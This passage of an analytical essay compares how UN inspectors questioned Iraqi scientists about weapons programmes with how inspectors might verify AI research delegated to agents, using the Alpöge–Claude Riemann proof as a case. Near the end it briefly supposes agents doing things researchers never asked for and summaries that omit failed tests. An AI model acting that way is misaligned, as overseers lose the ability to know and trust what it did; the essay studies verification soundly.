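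Iraq did much the same with its missile warheads. In 1992 inspectors examined fragments that Iraq described as the remains of chemical warheads, and saw no physical difference to make them suspicious. After the 1995 admissions, they sampled warhead fragments and found anthrax DNA. They could have taken samples in 1992, but Iraq's account had given them no reason to test for anthrax.

### VX: a gap in the declaration and what filled it

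VX is a nerve agent, more lethal than sarin and harder to make. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done only laboratory research on VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of key precursors, the chemicals used to make it, and had acquired about 650 tonnes of other precursors. Iraq also acknowledged that it had decided to conceal this work and that in 1991 it had secretly destroyed the VX, many of the chemicals and the relevant documents.

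UNMOVIC later listed what each method of inquiry had contributed. Purchase records revealed that Iraq had bought large quantities of precursors, and former suppliers helped to corroborate the records. Searches turned up some documents about VX, and defectors described work on putting it into weapons. Interviews exposed gaps in Iraq's declarations, and inspectors can use such gaps to decide where to look. For example, if a chemist mentions a production step that the declaration leaves out, inspectors can search the purchase records for the ingredients and equipment the step would have needed.

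Laboratory evidence came late because inspectors first had to know where to take samples. They found traces of VX breakdown products on production equipment only in 1997, after establishing that Iraq had produced VX and identifying the plant. The laboratories did not always agree. In 1998 one found VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads, and Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested other fragments. All found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, not necessarily VX. In March 2003 UNMOVIC still listed VX among the main unresolved questions.

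Iraq's chemists had struggled with one method of making VX and switched to a simpler one, which gave an impure intermediate product that they could supposedly store for months and convert into VX when needed. But a batch from April 1990 was of low purity and deteriorated within two days, and Iraq could not give inspectors a technical explanation. Iraq might have been hiding a better result, but UNMOVIC's account also makes it plausible that Iraq did not know why the batch had failed. Its staff had tried to apply laboratory results directly to industrial production and lacked the pure reference chemicals needed to measure what they had made. Records for 1989 and 1990 were missing, so UNMOVIC could not judge with confidence whether Iraq had mastered large-scale production.

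The chemists were more useful on the programme's aims. They told inspectors that it should have prioritised a stable supply of good-quality MPC, a precursor that would have allowed it to make either VX or sarin-type agents. UNMOVIC concluded that MPC production is a very good indicator of the scale of a nerve-agent programme, so future inspectors have a specific chemical to watch for.

### How the inspectors asked their questions

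UNMOVIC found that its own side's interviews suffered from poor recordings as well as vague questions and conflicting notes. Some audio was unintelligible and some video was almost useless, so inspectors who disagreed about an answer could not always settle it by replaying the recording. Interviewing techniques also varied with each inspector's personality and knowledge. UNMOVIC recommended that every team prepare a plan of questions and, just before the session, test its recording equipment.

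Translation was a more serious problem. Many of the interpreters came from other Middle Eastern countries, where words and expressions differ from those used in Iraq, and no interpreter could be expert in missile guidance, analytical chemistry and microbiology at once. When a second translator checked a document, the meaning often changed, sometimes markedly. Inspectors nevertheless tended to treat interviews like court testimony and pick apart the exact words, which UNMOVIC considered hazardous. An interpreter's mistake can look just like a witness changing his story, so inspectors who hunt for contradictions are especially likely to be misled. Many Iraqi scientists spoke fluent English, but UNMOVIC thought they should have the right to answer in their own language to avoid accidental misstatements.

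UNMOVIC also wanted interviewers to know their subject in detail. An interviewer who did not know how hospitals buy growth medium might have accepted the story about the clinics. Detailed knowledge can also clear people of suspicion. Yang recalls that inspectors sometimes found mislabelled vials in Iraqi freezers. Inspectors who had never worked in a laboratory suspected concealment, but the others knew that every laboratory makes clerical errors. Staff could usually explain the mistake, and if doubts remained, inspectors could culture the vial's contents.

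Technical conversation can also reveal how capable people are. At a veterinary vaccine plant, Yang's team watched the production process, talked to the staff and concluded that the staff did not know enough to make advanced vaccines. But Tucker warns that Iraqi engineers often pretended to be poorly trained to lower inspectors' expectations. The team's conclusion is safer than one drawn from conversation alone because the inspectors also saw the work.

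Inspectors must also decide how much of their own knowledge to reveal. Iraqi officials tried to find out what UNSCOM and the IAEA knew and then admitted roughly that much. Tucker observes that Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, so the inspectors stopped disclosing everything they had. But secrecy does not suit every kind of questioning. UNSCOM (1998) records that its experts gave an Iraqi delegation a written commentary on Iraq's biological declaration before a week of talks in March 1998. Advance notice lets officials look up figures and bring documents, but in an interview meant to test a cover story it would mainly have given them time to rehearse.

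### Two assessments of the interviews

The report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war, describes a minute of 16 January 2003 by John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee. Scarlett wrote that UNSCOM had found interviews "an extremely important tool", particularly on the biological programme, where other kinds of information were limited. His minute was a briefing on how UN inspectors were using interviews, written the day before Tony Blair met their head, Hans Blix, and urged him to hold interviews without minders. Scarlett was therefore helping to make a case for more interviews, but he made a fairly modest claim about what they could achieve. He expected them to uncover gaps in Iraq's cover story, much as UNMOVIC says they did for VX.

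UNMOVIC warned that a state that actively deceives inspectors can influence both documents and interviews, which leaves very little chance of finding hard evidence of biological weapons work. It considered extensive sampling the main technical tool that could have exposed Iraq's hidden production sites.

The history of Al Hakam gives some support to both views. Scarlett was right that interviews mattered, since inspectors used them to trace the ventilator. But the scientists kept to the official story until July 1995, and Iraq gave it up under pressure over purchases that it could not explain away. UNMOVIC's confidence in sampling is harder to reconcile with the negative results of 1991, although it explained such failures by pointing out that laboratories at the time were poor at analysing biological samples that contained disinfectants. Years later, laboratories with better methods found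 Iraq's anthrax strain in samples that they could not analyse properly in 1991. Inspectors could return to stored samples in a way that they could not return to a badly recorded interview.

Even a positive sample could support an incomplete account. In 1996 inspectors found raised levels of anthrax spores at dump sites in Al Hakam where Iraq said it had disposed of bulk agent. The finding fitted Iraq's account but could not show how much anthrax Iraq had dumped there. An unnamed member of the former programme later told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had made much more anthrax than it declared, using about 550 kilograms of growth medium that it had reported as lost. UNSCOM had suspected this from its own calculations, but it did not know about another disposal site, which Iraqi scientists revealed only in 2004.

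According to The Washington Times (2005), Taha told American interrogators that in April 1991 her staff moved anthrax from Al Hakam to a bungalow near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah. She said they deactivated it with chemicals later that year and dumped it near the palace, on land surrounded by a Special Republican Guard barracks. Telling a United Nations inspector this while Saddam Hussein was in power would have taken some courage.

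## The interviews of 2002–2003: access, fear and denials that could not be proved

The main reason the Iraq Survey Group heard for the silence of Taha's staff about the anthrax near the palace was fear that regime officials would find out. Nobody outside Iraq knew about this anthrax in November 2002, when the Security Council drew up a new mandate for inspections, but the Council expected scientists to be afraid of their government. It gave inspectors the right to question them without Iraqi officials present and, if necessary, in another country.

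Resolution 1441, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), required Iraq to give UNMOVIC and the IAEA immediate and private access to anyone they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose how and where to hold interviews, exclude government observers, and help interviewees and their families leave Iraq. They were also entitled to the names of everyone who was working or had ever worked on the banned programmes. The Council asked other governments to suggest people to interview. It warned Iraq that false statements in its declarations, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach".

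These duties fell on the Iraqi government. A scientist could still refuse a private interview, and inspectors had no good way to tell whether the scientist had chosen to refuse or had been ordered to.

### Observers, tapes and refusals

Iraq gave the IAEA an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, with their current places of work. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the list covered the great majority of the people who mattered, especially those who had worked on centrifuges. The IAEA talked to staff during site visits and also interviewed 17 people it chose. At first they refused to talk without an Iraqi observer in the room. Later they agreed to come alone but asked to be taped. Eventually two people talked in private with no tape.

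Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the interviewees had insisted on keeping the tapes of their interviews, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. They may have wanted the tapes for protection. Without a recording, a scientist who met inspectors alone could not show officials that he had given nothing away.

UNMOVIC had more trouble. By 28 January it had made 16 requests for private interviews to 13 people, and none had agreed, according to an IAEA press statement (2003). In UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*, a spokesman described one man who came to the Al Hayat Hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on a witness. People began to agree in February. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that a senior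 scientist talked to UNMOVIC for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half.

Most of UNMOVIC's private interviews took place in its last three weeks in Iraq. UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision* reported ten after 28 February, the tenth with a man who had helped destroy chemical precursors in 1991. Five others fell through in the same period. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives a final count of 14 private interviews out of 54 requested. ElBaradei thought growing international pressure might explain why Iraq had become more cooperative.

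UNMOVIC and the IAEA responded differently when people refused to be interviewed in private. In late January, two people would not talk to UNMOVIC without a witness, and it interviewed neither of them. At about the same time, an IAEA team went to a former uranium plant to interview someone in private. That person also refused, according to another press statement from the IAEA (2003), so the team held the interview with an Iraqi official present. ElBaradei explained that the IAEA accepted poor interview conditions because it could check the answers against other sources.

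This was sensible for the IAEA, which had a large archive on the nuclear programme. UNMOVIC particularly needed witnesses to events that had left no documents, such as the destruction of weapons in 1991. If a witness answered in front of an official, UNMOVIC would have had little to check the answer against.

The IAEA found most of its 17 interviews a significant help. It learned from the staff list and conversations with centrifuge experts what many members of the old centrifuge group had done and where they had gone. Fewer than a third still worked for the group's successor company, and the core of expertise that existed in 1990 seemed to have broken up. This was better evidence than a denial because inspectors could check it by visiting people at their new jobs.

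### The argument over interviews abroad

ElBaradei told the Council that interviews outside Iraq might be the best way to make sure people spoke freely, and that the IAEA would soon request some. The IAEA settled the arrangements, including the location and guarantees of asylum, but inspections stopped before anyone travelled.

Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, had never been a great supporter of interviewing Iraqi scientists abroad. In the PNNL conversations, his colleague Laura recalls that people who thought scientists would feel safer abroad put the IAEA under considerable pressure in 2002 to accept the idea. Baute objects that a scientist would have left his whole family behind, so if Iraq had told him to hide something, he would have been no freer to talk in another country. Baute preferred to get as much as possible out of interviews in Iraq, even with officials in the room.

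The resolution partly met this objection by letting families travel too. But a scientist who took his wife and children might still leave parents, brothers and sisters in Iraq. Agreeing to go would also have suggested to officials that he had something to tell. A scientist who knew of no secret programme would have had to take these risks, and perhaps give up his home and job, only to repeat abroad what he had already said in Baghdad.

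The anthrax at the palace partly supports the case for interviews abroad, because fear of the regime had kept people silent. Taha and her colleagues talked after the regime fell, but by then Saddam Hussein could no longer punish their relatives. Their candour therefore does not show that they would have talked in a foreign hotel in early 2003.

Iraqis who had already left were freer to speak, and the IAEA interviewed three exiles in early 2003. But people who could speak freely were not necessarily accurate. Hans Blix said in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, that many of the suspected sites on intelligence agencies' lists had come from defectors. UNMOVIC found something at only three of the sites the agencies suggested, and none of it was related to weapons of mass destruction.

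### Which denials were true

The Iraqi government maintained throughout that it had destroyed all its prohibited weapons. The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, though it had too little time to finish its review. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Neither body could have reported finding no evidence if a scientist had credibly admitted otherwise.

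After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could search the whole country, read captured documents and question prisoners. It largely confirmed the denial. In *Nuclear*, the group concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The group also judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from a small number of old, abandoned munitions, and it saw no credible sign of new production. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles.

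The Iraq Survey Group also relied on interviews, and many of its witnesses were poor. The Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* describes prisoners who feared prosecution, blamed people who had died or fled, and told interrogators things the interrogators already knew. One of them, Ali Hasan al-Majid, talked colourfully and at length without giving substantial information. But interrogators could check testimony against captured papers, so the Group's conclusions about weapons rest on more than the prisoners' word. When interrogators showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a document about his part in allocating oil contracts, he gave them details of the corruption.

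Some of what Iraq had said or implied was false, though, most clearly about its missiles. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. The Iraq Survey Group later found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and for a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, although none had reached production. Iraq's intelligence service had also run undeclared laboratories that worked on poisons for assassination, including ricin, according to an annex to the Group's final report.

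Two scientists from the enrichment programme had kept documents and technology because they expected the work to resume one day. According to the Group, they had apparently acted on their own. If so, Iraqi officials could have sincerely but wrongly told inspectors that they had handed everything over. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that "principal-agent problems" pervaded the Iraqi system. Such problems arise when leaders depend on subordinates who have their own interests and know things that the leaders do not. Taha's staff, for example, kept the palace dumping secret from officials as well as from inspectors.

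### Why inspectors doubted true statements

In early 2003 Blix put anthrax high on his list of unresolved issues, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, dwelt on it in making the case for war to the Security Council, as The Washington Times recounted. Blix later said that anthrax was the only case in which UNMOVIC had come very close to asserting that Iraq still had something, but after going through the evidence with his scientists he decided that it was not compelling. Iraq had given UNMOVIC the names of people who had helped to destroy the anthrax, but the inspectors had to leave before they could interview them.

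Iraq truthfully said that it no longer had the anthrax. But its account of where the anthrax had gone left out the palace, so inspectors could not make the quantities add up. The people who withheld that detail were protecting themselves from their own government. Inspectors could not distinguish the resulting gap from one left by hiding anthrax.

After Iraq's false declarations in the early 1990s, inspectors began to investigate much as detectives would, rather than just check what Iraq declared. UNMOVIC writes that Iraq then found it almost impossible to remove the suspicion that it was holding back more. Inspectors grew more sceptical after 1995, just when Iraq's declarations were becoming more reliable. In 2007, UNMOVIC judged that much of what these later declarations said was accurate, with a few exceptions such as the disposal of the anthrax.

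Iraq had made matters worse by secretly destroying its weapons and records, including those for VX. It told inspectors that some of its later figures came from memory, guesses or working backwards from other numbers. Inspectors doubted these figures and wanted more precise ones. But people asked for quantities from several years earlier will disagree with each other and with any surviving records, whether they are honestly trying to remember or inventing an answer. A report from early 2003 attributed most of the open questions to a lack of documents, testimony from participants or physical evidence (UNMOVIC, 2003).

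Iraq had little to gain from admitting more. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a cheater's dilemma, because new revelations made it unlikely that the Security Council would lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraqi officials often complained that whatever they did, inspectors would want more. South Africa and Libya avoided this problem by admitting to their past programmes and inviting inspectors in, and the inspectors accepted their declarations.

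None of this fully explains why Iraq behaved as it did if it had no weapons. Blix speculated that its leaders were too proud to allow more intrusion than the resolutions required, or that they liked other countries to suspect they still had some.

Physical remains sometimes supported Iraq's account. UNSCOM had dug up 24 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed, and in early 2003 Iraq excavated another 104 at the same site while UNMOVIC watched. Liquid from two of them tested positive for anthrax. The other 29 bombs were still missing, and inspectors could not tell from the digging alone whether they had rusted away, lay somewhere else or still worked. Blix warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing", but he thought inspectors could not be confident that such items were gone.

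### How much a denial is worth

Interviews are more useful for exposing an activity than for showing that it did not happen. If a scientist admits to a production run, inspectors can look for the building, the supplier and the residue, but a denial may leave them with nowhere in particular to look. A denial is also weak evidence when guilty and innocent people are about equally likely to give it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that a secret programme exists, that a scientist working in it would deny it 95 times out of 100, and that a scientist with nothing to hide would always deny it. One denial should then lower the inspector's estimate only from 50 percent to about 49.

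More witnesses help, but only if they might slip up independently. With the same invented figures, 17 independent denials would lower the probability to about 29 percent. If all 17 witnesses had received the same briefing and feared the same officials, their denials would lower it much less. Private interviews can make a denial more informative because they raise the chance that someone who knows about a programme will admit it. Inspectors therefore had good reason to insist on privacy even if they expected to hear the same answers.

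Even an honest denial covers only what the witness knows. The IAEA's list named people from the old nuclear programme, and a new programme could have hired others. Britain gave UNMOVIC a database of about 6,000 names, according to the Iraq Inquiry, but had limited information about anyone who had worked on weapons after 1991. A researcher who delegates experiments to AI agents may know even less than a scientist in a compartmentalised programme. She can truthfully say that she never asked for a restricted experiment and still not know whether the agents ran one.

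Inspectors could assess a denial better when Iraq offered an innocent explanation that they could check. Some governments suspected that high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets and provided design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples. The IAEA compared these with what Iraqi staff said in interviews. It learned that engineers had first set the tubes' tolerances, the permitted errors in their dimensions, before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Several committees changed the specifications after attempts to copy the rockets went badly, which explained odd changes in the tolerances that might otherwise have looked suspicious. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one.

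The IAEA also cleared Iraq of the accusation that it had agreed to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. Iraq and Niger both denied the deal. Inspectors compared the supposed contract papers with genuine correspondence from Niger and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the papers were forged. The IAEA noted that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to import uranium, and said it would keep investigating.

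## What researchers can explain about work they delegated to AI

Iraqi engineers could tell the IAEA why the tolerances of their aluminium tubes had changed. When researchers delegate their experiments to AI agents, there may be nobody who can give that kind of answer. In a well-documented example from mathematics, a mathematician and an AI model proved a famous conjecture in November 2026, and other experts could not follow his outline of the argument.

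### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician, Levent Alpöge, works at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

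Alpöge also posted a short note about how he and Claude had worked. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem. He then steered the work to the part of the full problem that resembled the simplified one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

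He gives one example out of what he says were tens. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a related theorem using multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish fellow mathematicians.

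So Alpöge did much more than type in a request. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without his guidance over several months. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had simply challenged Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, although it made progress on a related problem. But the comparison can't isolate what Alpöge's guidance contributed, because his timeline of the advances behind the proof starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI that was not available in August, and he may have used a better version of Claude.

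### Checking a proof without following it

Nobody had to understand the argument to establish that it was correct. Lean breaks a proof into steps so small that a program called a kernel can check each one against the rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared one day after the release and certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was right. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
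- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The communities ran the proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case somebody had hidden malicious code in the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, made his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

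A test like this would be useful to arms inspectors because it works even if they distrust everyone who produced the proof. For a method of training AI models, the nearest equivalent is to run the method again and see whether the new model performs as well as the first. That needs far more computing power and gives a less exact answer. Both tests apply only to the finished product. The Lean files establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they would not help an inspector learn when the work began, who approved it or what Claude tried before it found a proof.

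An author can also understand an argument that is not yet a proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the same problem without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo could presumably answer questions about any page of his draft, so he would do much better than Alpöge in an interview about method.

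### What people could explain afterwards

Alpöge's outline baffled specialists. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes one who thought it read as though an insane person had written it and took it seriously only because of the Lean code. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. He also wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. An inspector who compared the two page counts would have found a meaningless discrepancy to pursue.

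Researchers can explain parts of the proof, though. Within days, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divided it into three stages and linked them to the Lean code. The first sets an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second uses this limit to rule out any zero of the zeta function to the right of a particular line, because such a zero would make the sums exceed the limit. The third uses a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the left as well, so they must all lie on the line, as Riemann conjectured. Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

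With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after its release and a 265-page version one day later. The guide reduces the hard stage to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not prove them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. By 1 December the mathematician Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof to hundreds of people in Cambridge, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* recounts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson nevertheless expects distilling the ideas to take years.

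An inspector who had shown Alpöge's outline to that baffled specialist might well have mistaken Alpöge for a spokesperson, like the men Iraq sent to talk about centrifuges they had not built. A more specific question could have prevented that mistake. The strangest detail in his note, the chain of √X theta lifts, matches the Lean code, since the illustrated guide to the proof's architecture lists chains of about that length among the tools of the first stage. Alpöge could name a decision that mattered and say roughly what problem it solved, and an outsider could then find it in the files. However, an inspector could not confirm from the files that the suggestion came from Claude, and would need the transcripts of their sessions for that.

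The August result was better explained from the start. Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied its paper, validated the argument and wrote a concise note for other experts. Two outside specialists also examined the paper. An investigator should probably interview the two Anthropic mathematicians before the person who issued the challenge. People can understand work they did not do if they are given time to study it, but a company in a hurry may not give them that time when a computer has already confirmed the result.

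### Whom to ask

Inspectors in Iraq could usually assume that one person, or a small group, had thought of a design, worked on it and could answer questions about it. Mathematicians made a similar assumption about authors. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer further questions. AI models can do some of these things but not all, and mathematicians disagree about how to divide them up.

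Companies credit authorship in different ways. Google DeepMind still lists its researchers by name. Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of papers. OpenAI signs its mathematical results as a company, and when the magazine asked why one paper carried no names, a spokesperson replied that it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". That may be a fair way to share the credit, but it gives an inspector no named person to interview.

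How much a named person could add also varies widely. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's reporting. Alpöge can describe months of decisions about where to go next. Somebody who typed one prompt and received a proof can describe little except the prompt, and may have forgotten that if it was one of several hundred.

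### How much AI research people delegate

Researchers at AI companies fall somewhere between these cases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI has reasons to stress that people remain in charge, but if its account of its own staff is roughly right, its researchers could still tell an inspector most of what she would want to know about a project's purpose and main turning points.

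A second OpenAI post titled *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measured how often agents completed research tasks without help. The company estimated that in October they completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

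Judging by those last two figures, researchers will probably lose more know-how in some tasks than in others. When an agent fails at a piece of code, a person presumably has to step in and learns something about the problem. But if agents do most of the monitoring, researchers will see fewer runs go wrong, and failed attempts are what inspectors found hardest to learn about from Iraqi documents.

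OpenAI's success rates do not measure how well researchers understand the work. A researcher may read every line of a task that an agent finished alone, or may glance at the summary and accept the result. The spending figures indicate that researchers leave much of the agents' text unread. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. Even the smaller sum almost certainly buys more text than anyone can read in a working day.

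A method for training AI models may also be harder to explain afterwards than a mathematical proof. The Lean files contain everything that makes the Riemann proof valid, so Rubinstein and others can work out the reasons without Alpöge's help. A training recipe that agents found by trial and error may include no explanation of why it works, so somebody would have to run new experiments to find out, and might not succeed.

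### What people learn when AI helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people understand work they have just done with AI. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each engineer had to write two short programs with Trio. Shen and Tamkin gave a random half of the engineers an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone on the ideas they had just used.

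The engineers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably explains much of the difference. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that could have been due to chance.

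Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40 percent, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only conceptual questions, scored 65 percent or more. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have done well however they used it.

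The experiment was small and lasted about an hour, and most participants were new to the material. A senior AI researcher can fill many gaps from general knowledge, but she would also be delegating days of work to agents rather than asking an assistant for help with a few lines, which probably leaves her further from the details. The study is reasonable evidence that delegation reduces what people can explain, particularly about failures, and that the loss depends on whether they ask questions along the way. Its scores don't show how well an AI researcher would do in an interview.

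An inspector can apply the second point by asking a researcher how she supervised her agents. If she says she questioned them every evening about what had gone wrong, she should remember some of the answers. If she says she read only the final summary, it would be unsurprising that she doesn't know the rest.

### Requiring authors to explain their papers

Some academic institutions no longer assume that authors understand what they submit. For its 2027 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their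 names.

Hexagon, a new server where mathematicians post papers before publication, relies on disclosure instead. Somebody must take responsibility for each paper, often under the label "Contributed by", and must state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. These disclosures depend on the contributor's honesty, and Johannes Schmitt, another of the mathematicians behind the declaration on AI, told Quanta Magazine that some authors already conceal their use of AI, including people who publish long technical manuscripts outside their own field.

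A video is harder to fake than a statement, but it is poorly suited to an inspector's purposes. The author chooses what to cover, can rehearse, and faces no follow-up questions, which are the conditions in which Iraq's spokespersons did best. STOC wants to know whether an author understands the paper and does not much mind if that understanding came after the work, but an inspector also wants to know whether the author was there when the work was done.

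A modified form of the rule could still help inspectors. An agreement on AI research might require a named researcher to record an explanation of each large project when it ends, including what the agents tried and abandoned. To do this, she would have to study the work while the transcripts still existed. Inspectors could later question her and compare her answers with the recorded explanation. A dishonest laboratory could record a false account, but its later answers would have to be consistent with it.

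### What the researcher still knows

Suppose inspectors visit the researcher who wrote two paragraphs of instructions and left her agents to run several hundred experiments. The table lists what she can probably tell the inspectors, assuming she is honest and made the main decisions herself.

| Question | Can she answer? | What inspectors could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| What was the project for, and who approved it? | Yes | Messages, budget requests, her managers |
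| How much computing power did it use, where and when? | Roughly | Bills and the cluster's logs |
| Why did she continue, scale up or stop? | Usually | Dates and sizes of the larger runs |
| What did the project produce? | Yes | The recipe and the trained model |
| Why does the method work? | Perhaps not, and possibly nobody can | New experiments |
| What did the agents try and drop? | Only what she read at the time | Transcripts |
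| Did the agents do anything she had not asked for? | Not reliably | Transcripts and the cluster's logs |

The first four answers cover much of what inspectors would need to establish under an agreement on AI research, such as whether a project aimed at a restricted result and whether it began after the restrictions took effect. An inspector can ask for these answers without knowing much about machine learning, and can check them against records that the researcher may not control.

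A scientist's account of the results is less reliable than it looks, because she may know them only from a summary that an agent wrote. If the agent left out a failed test or misread a measurement, she will repeat the error without knowing it.

Researchers may also stop making the decisions themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system chose which experiments to scale up, the person nominally in charge might know only the project's overall goal and cost, and inspectors could learn little else by interviewing them.

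### How suspicious a failed explanation should make an inspector

A researcher who can't explain her method to an inspector may be a spokesperson, or she may have delegated the work to AI. How much weight the inspector should give each possibility depends on how often real researchers can't explain their methods.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 people a laboratory puts forward, 20 are spokespersons and 80 are the work's real authors. Ninety percent of the spokespersons, or 18 people, cannot explain the method. If the authors did the research by hand, perhaps 10 percent of them, or 8 people, cannot explain it either. When someone cannot explain the method, the chance that they are a spokesperson therefore rises from 20 percent to 69 percent (18 of 26), and the inspector has good reason to demand somebody else.

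Now suppose the authors delegated their experiments and 70 percent of them cannot explain the result. That makes 56 authors and the same 18 spokespersons who fail to explain it, so the chance that a person who fails is a spokesperson is 18 in 74, or 24 percent. The inspector has learned almost nothing from the failed explanation. If she insisted on meeting the person who really did the work, as her predecessors did in Iraq, she would be wrong about three times in four, and an honest laboratory would have nobody else to send.

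On these figures, a good explanation would still be reassuring, since only 2 of the 26 people who could give one would be spokespersons. But that assumes spokespersons remain as badly prepared as Iraq's were. Rubinstein had no part in finding the Riemann proof, yet he posted a long guide to it within a day with help from AI models. A laboratory could use the same models to prepare a spokesperson. If half the spokespersons could explain the method after such a briefing, 10 of them would give a good explanation, along with 24 real authors. A witness who explained the method well would then have a 29 percent chance of being a spokesperson, against 15 percent for one who could not, so an inspector would have slightly more reason to suspect the witness with the better explanation.

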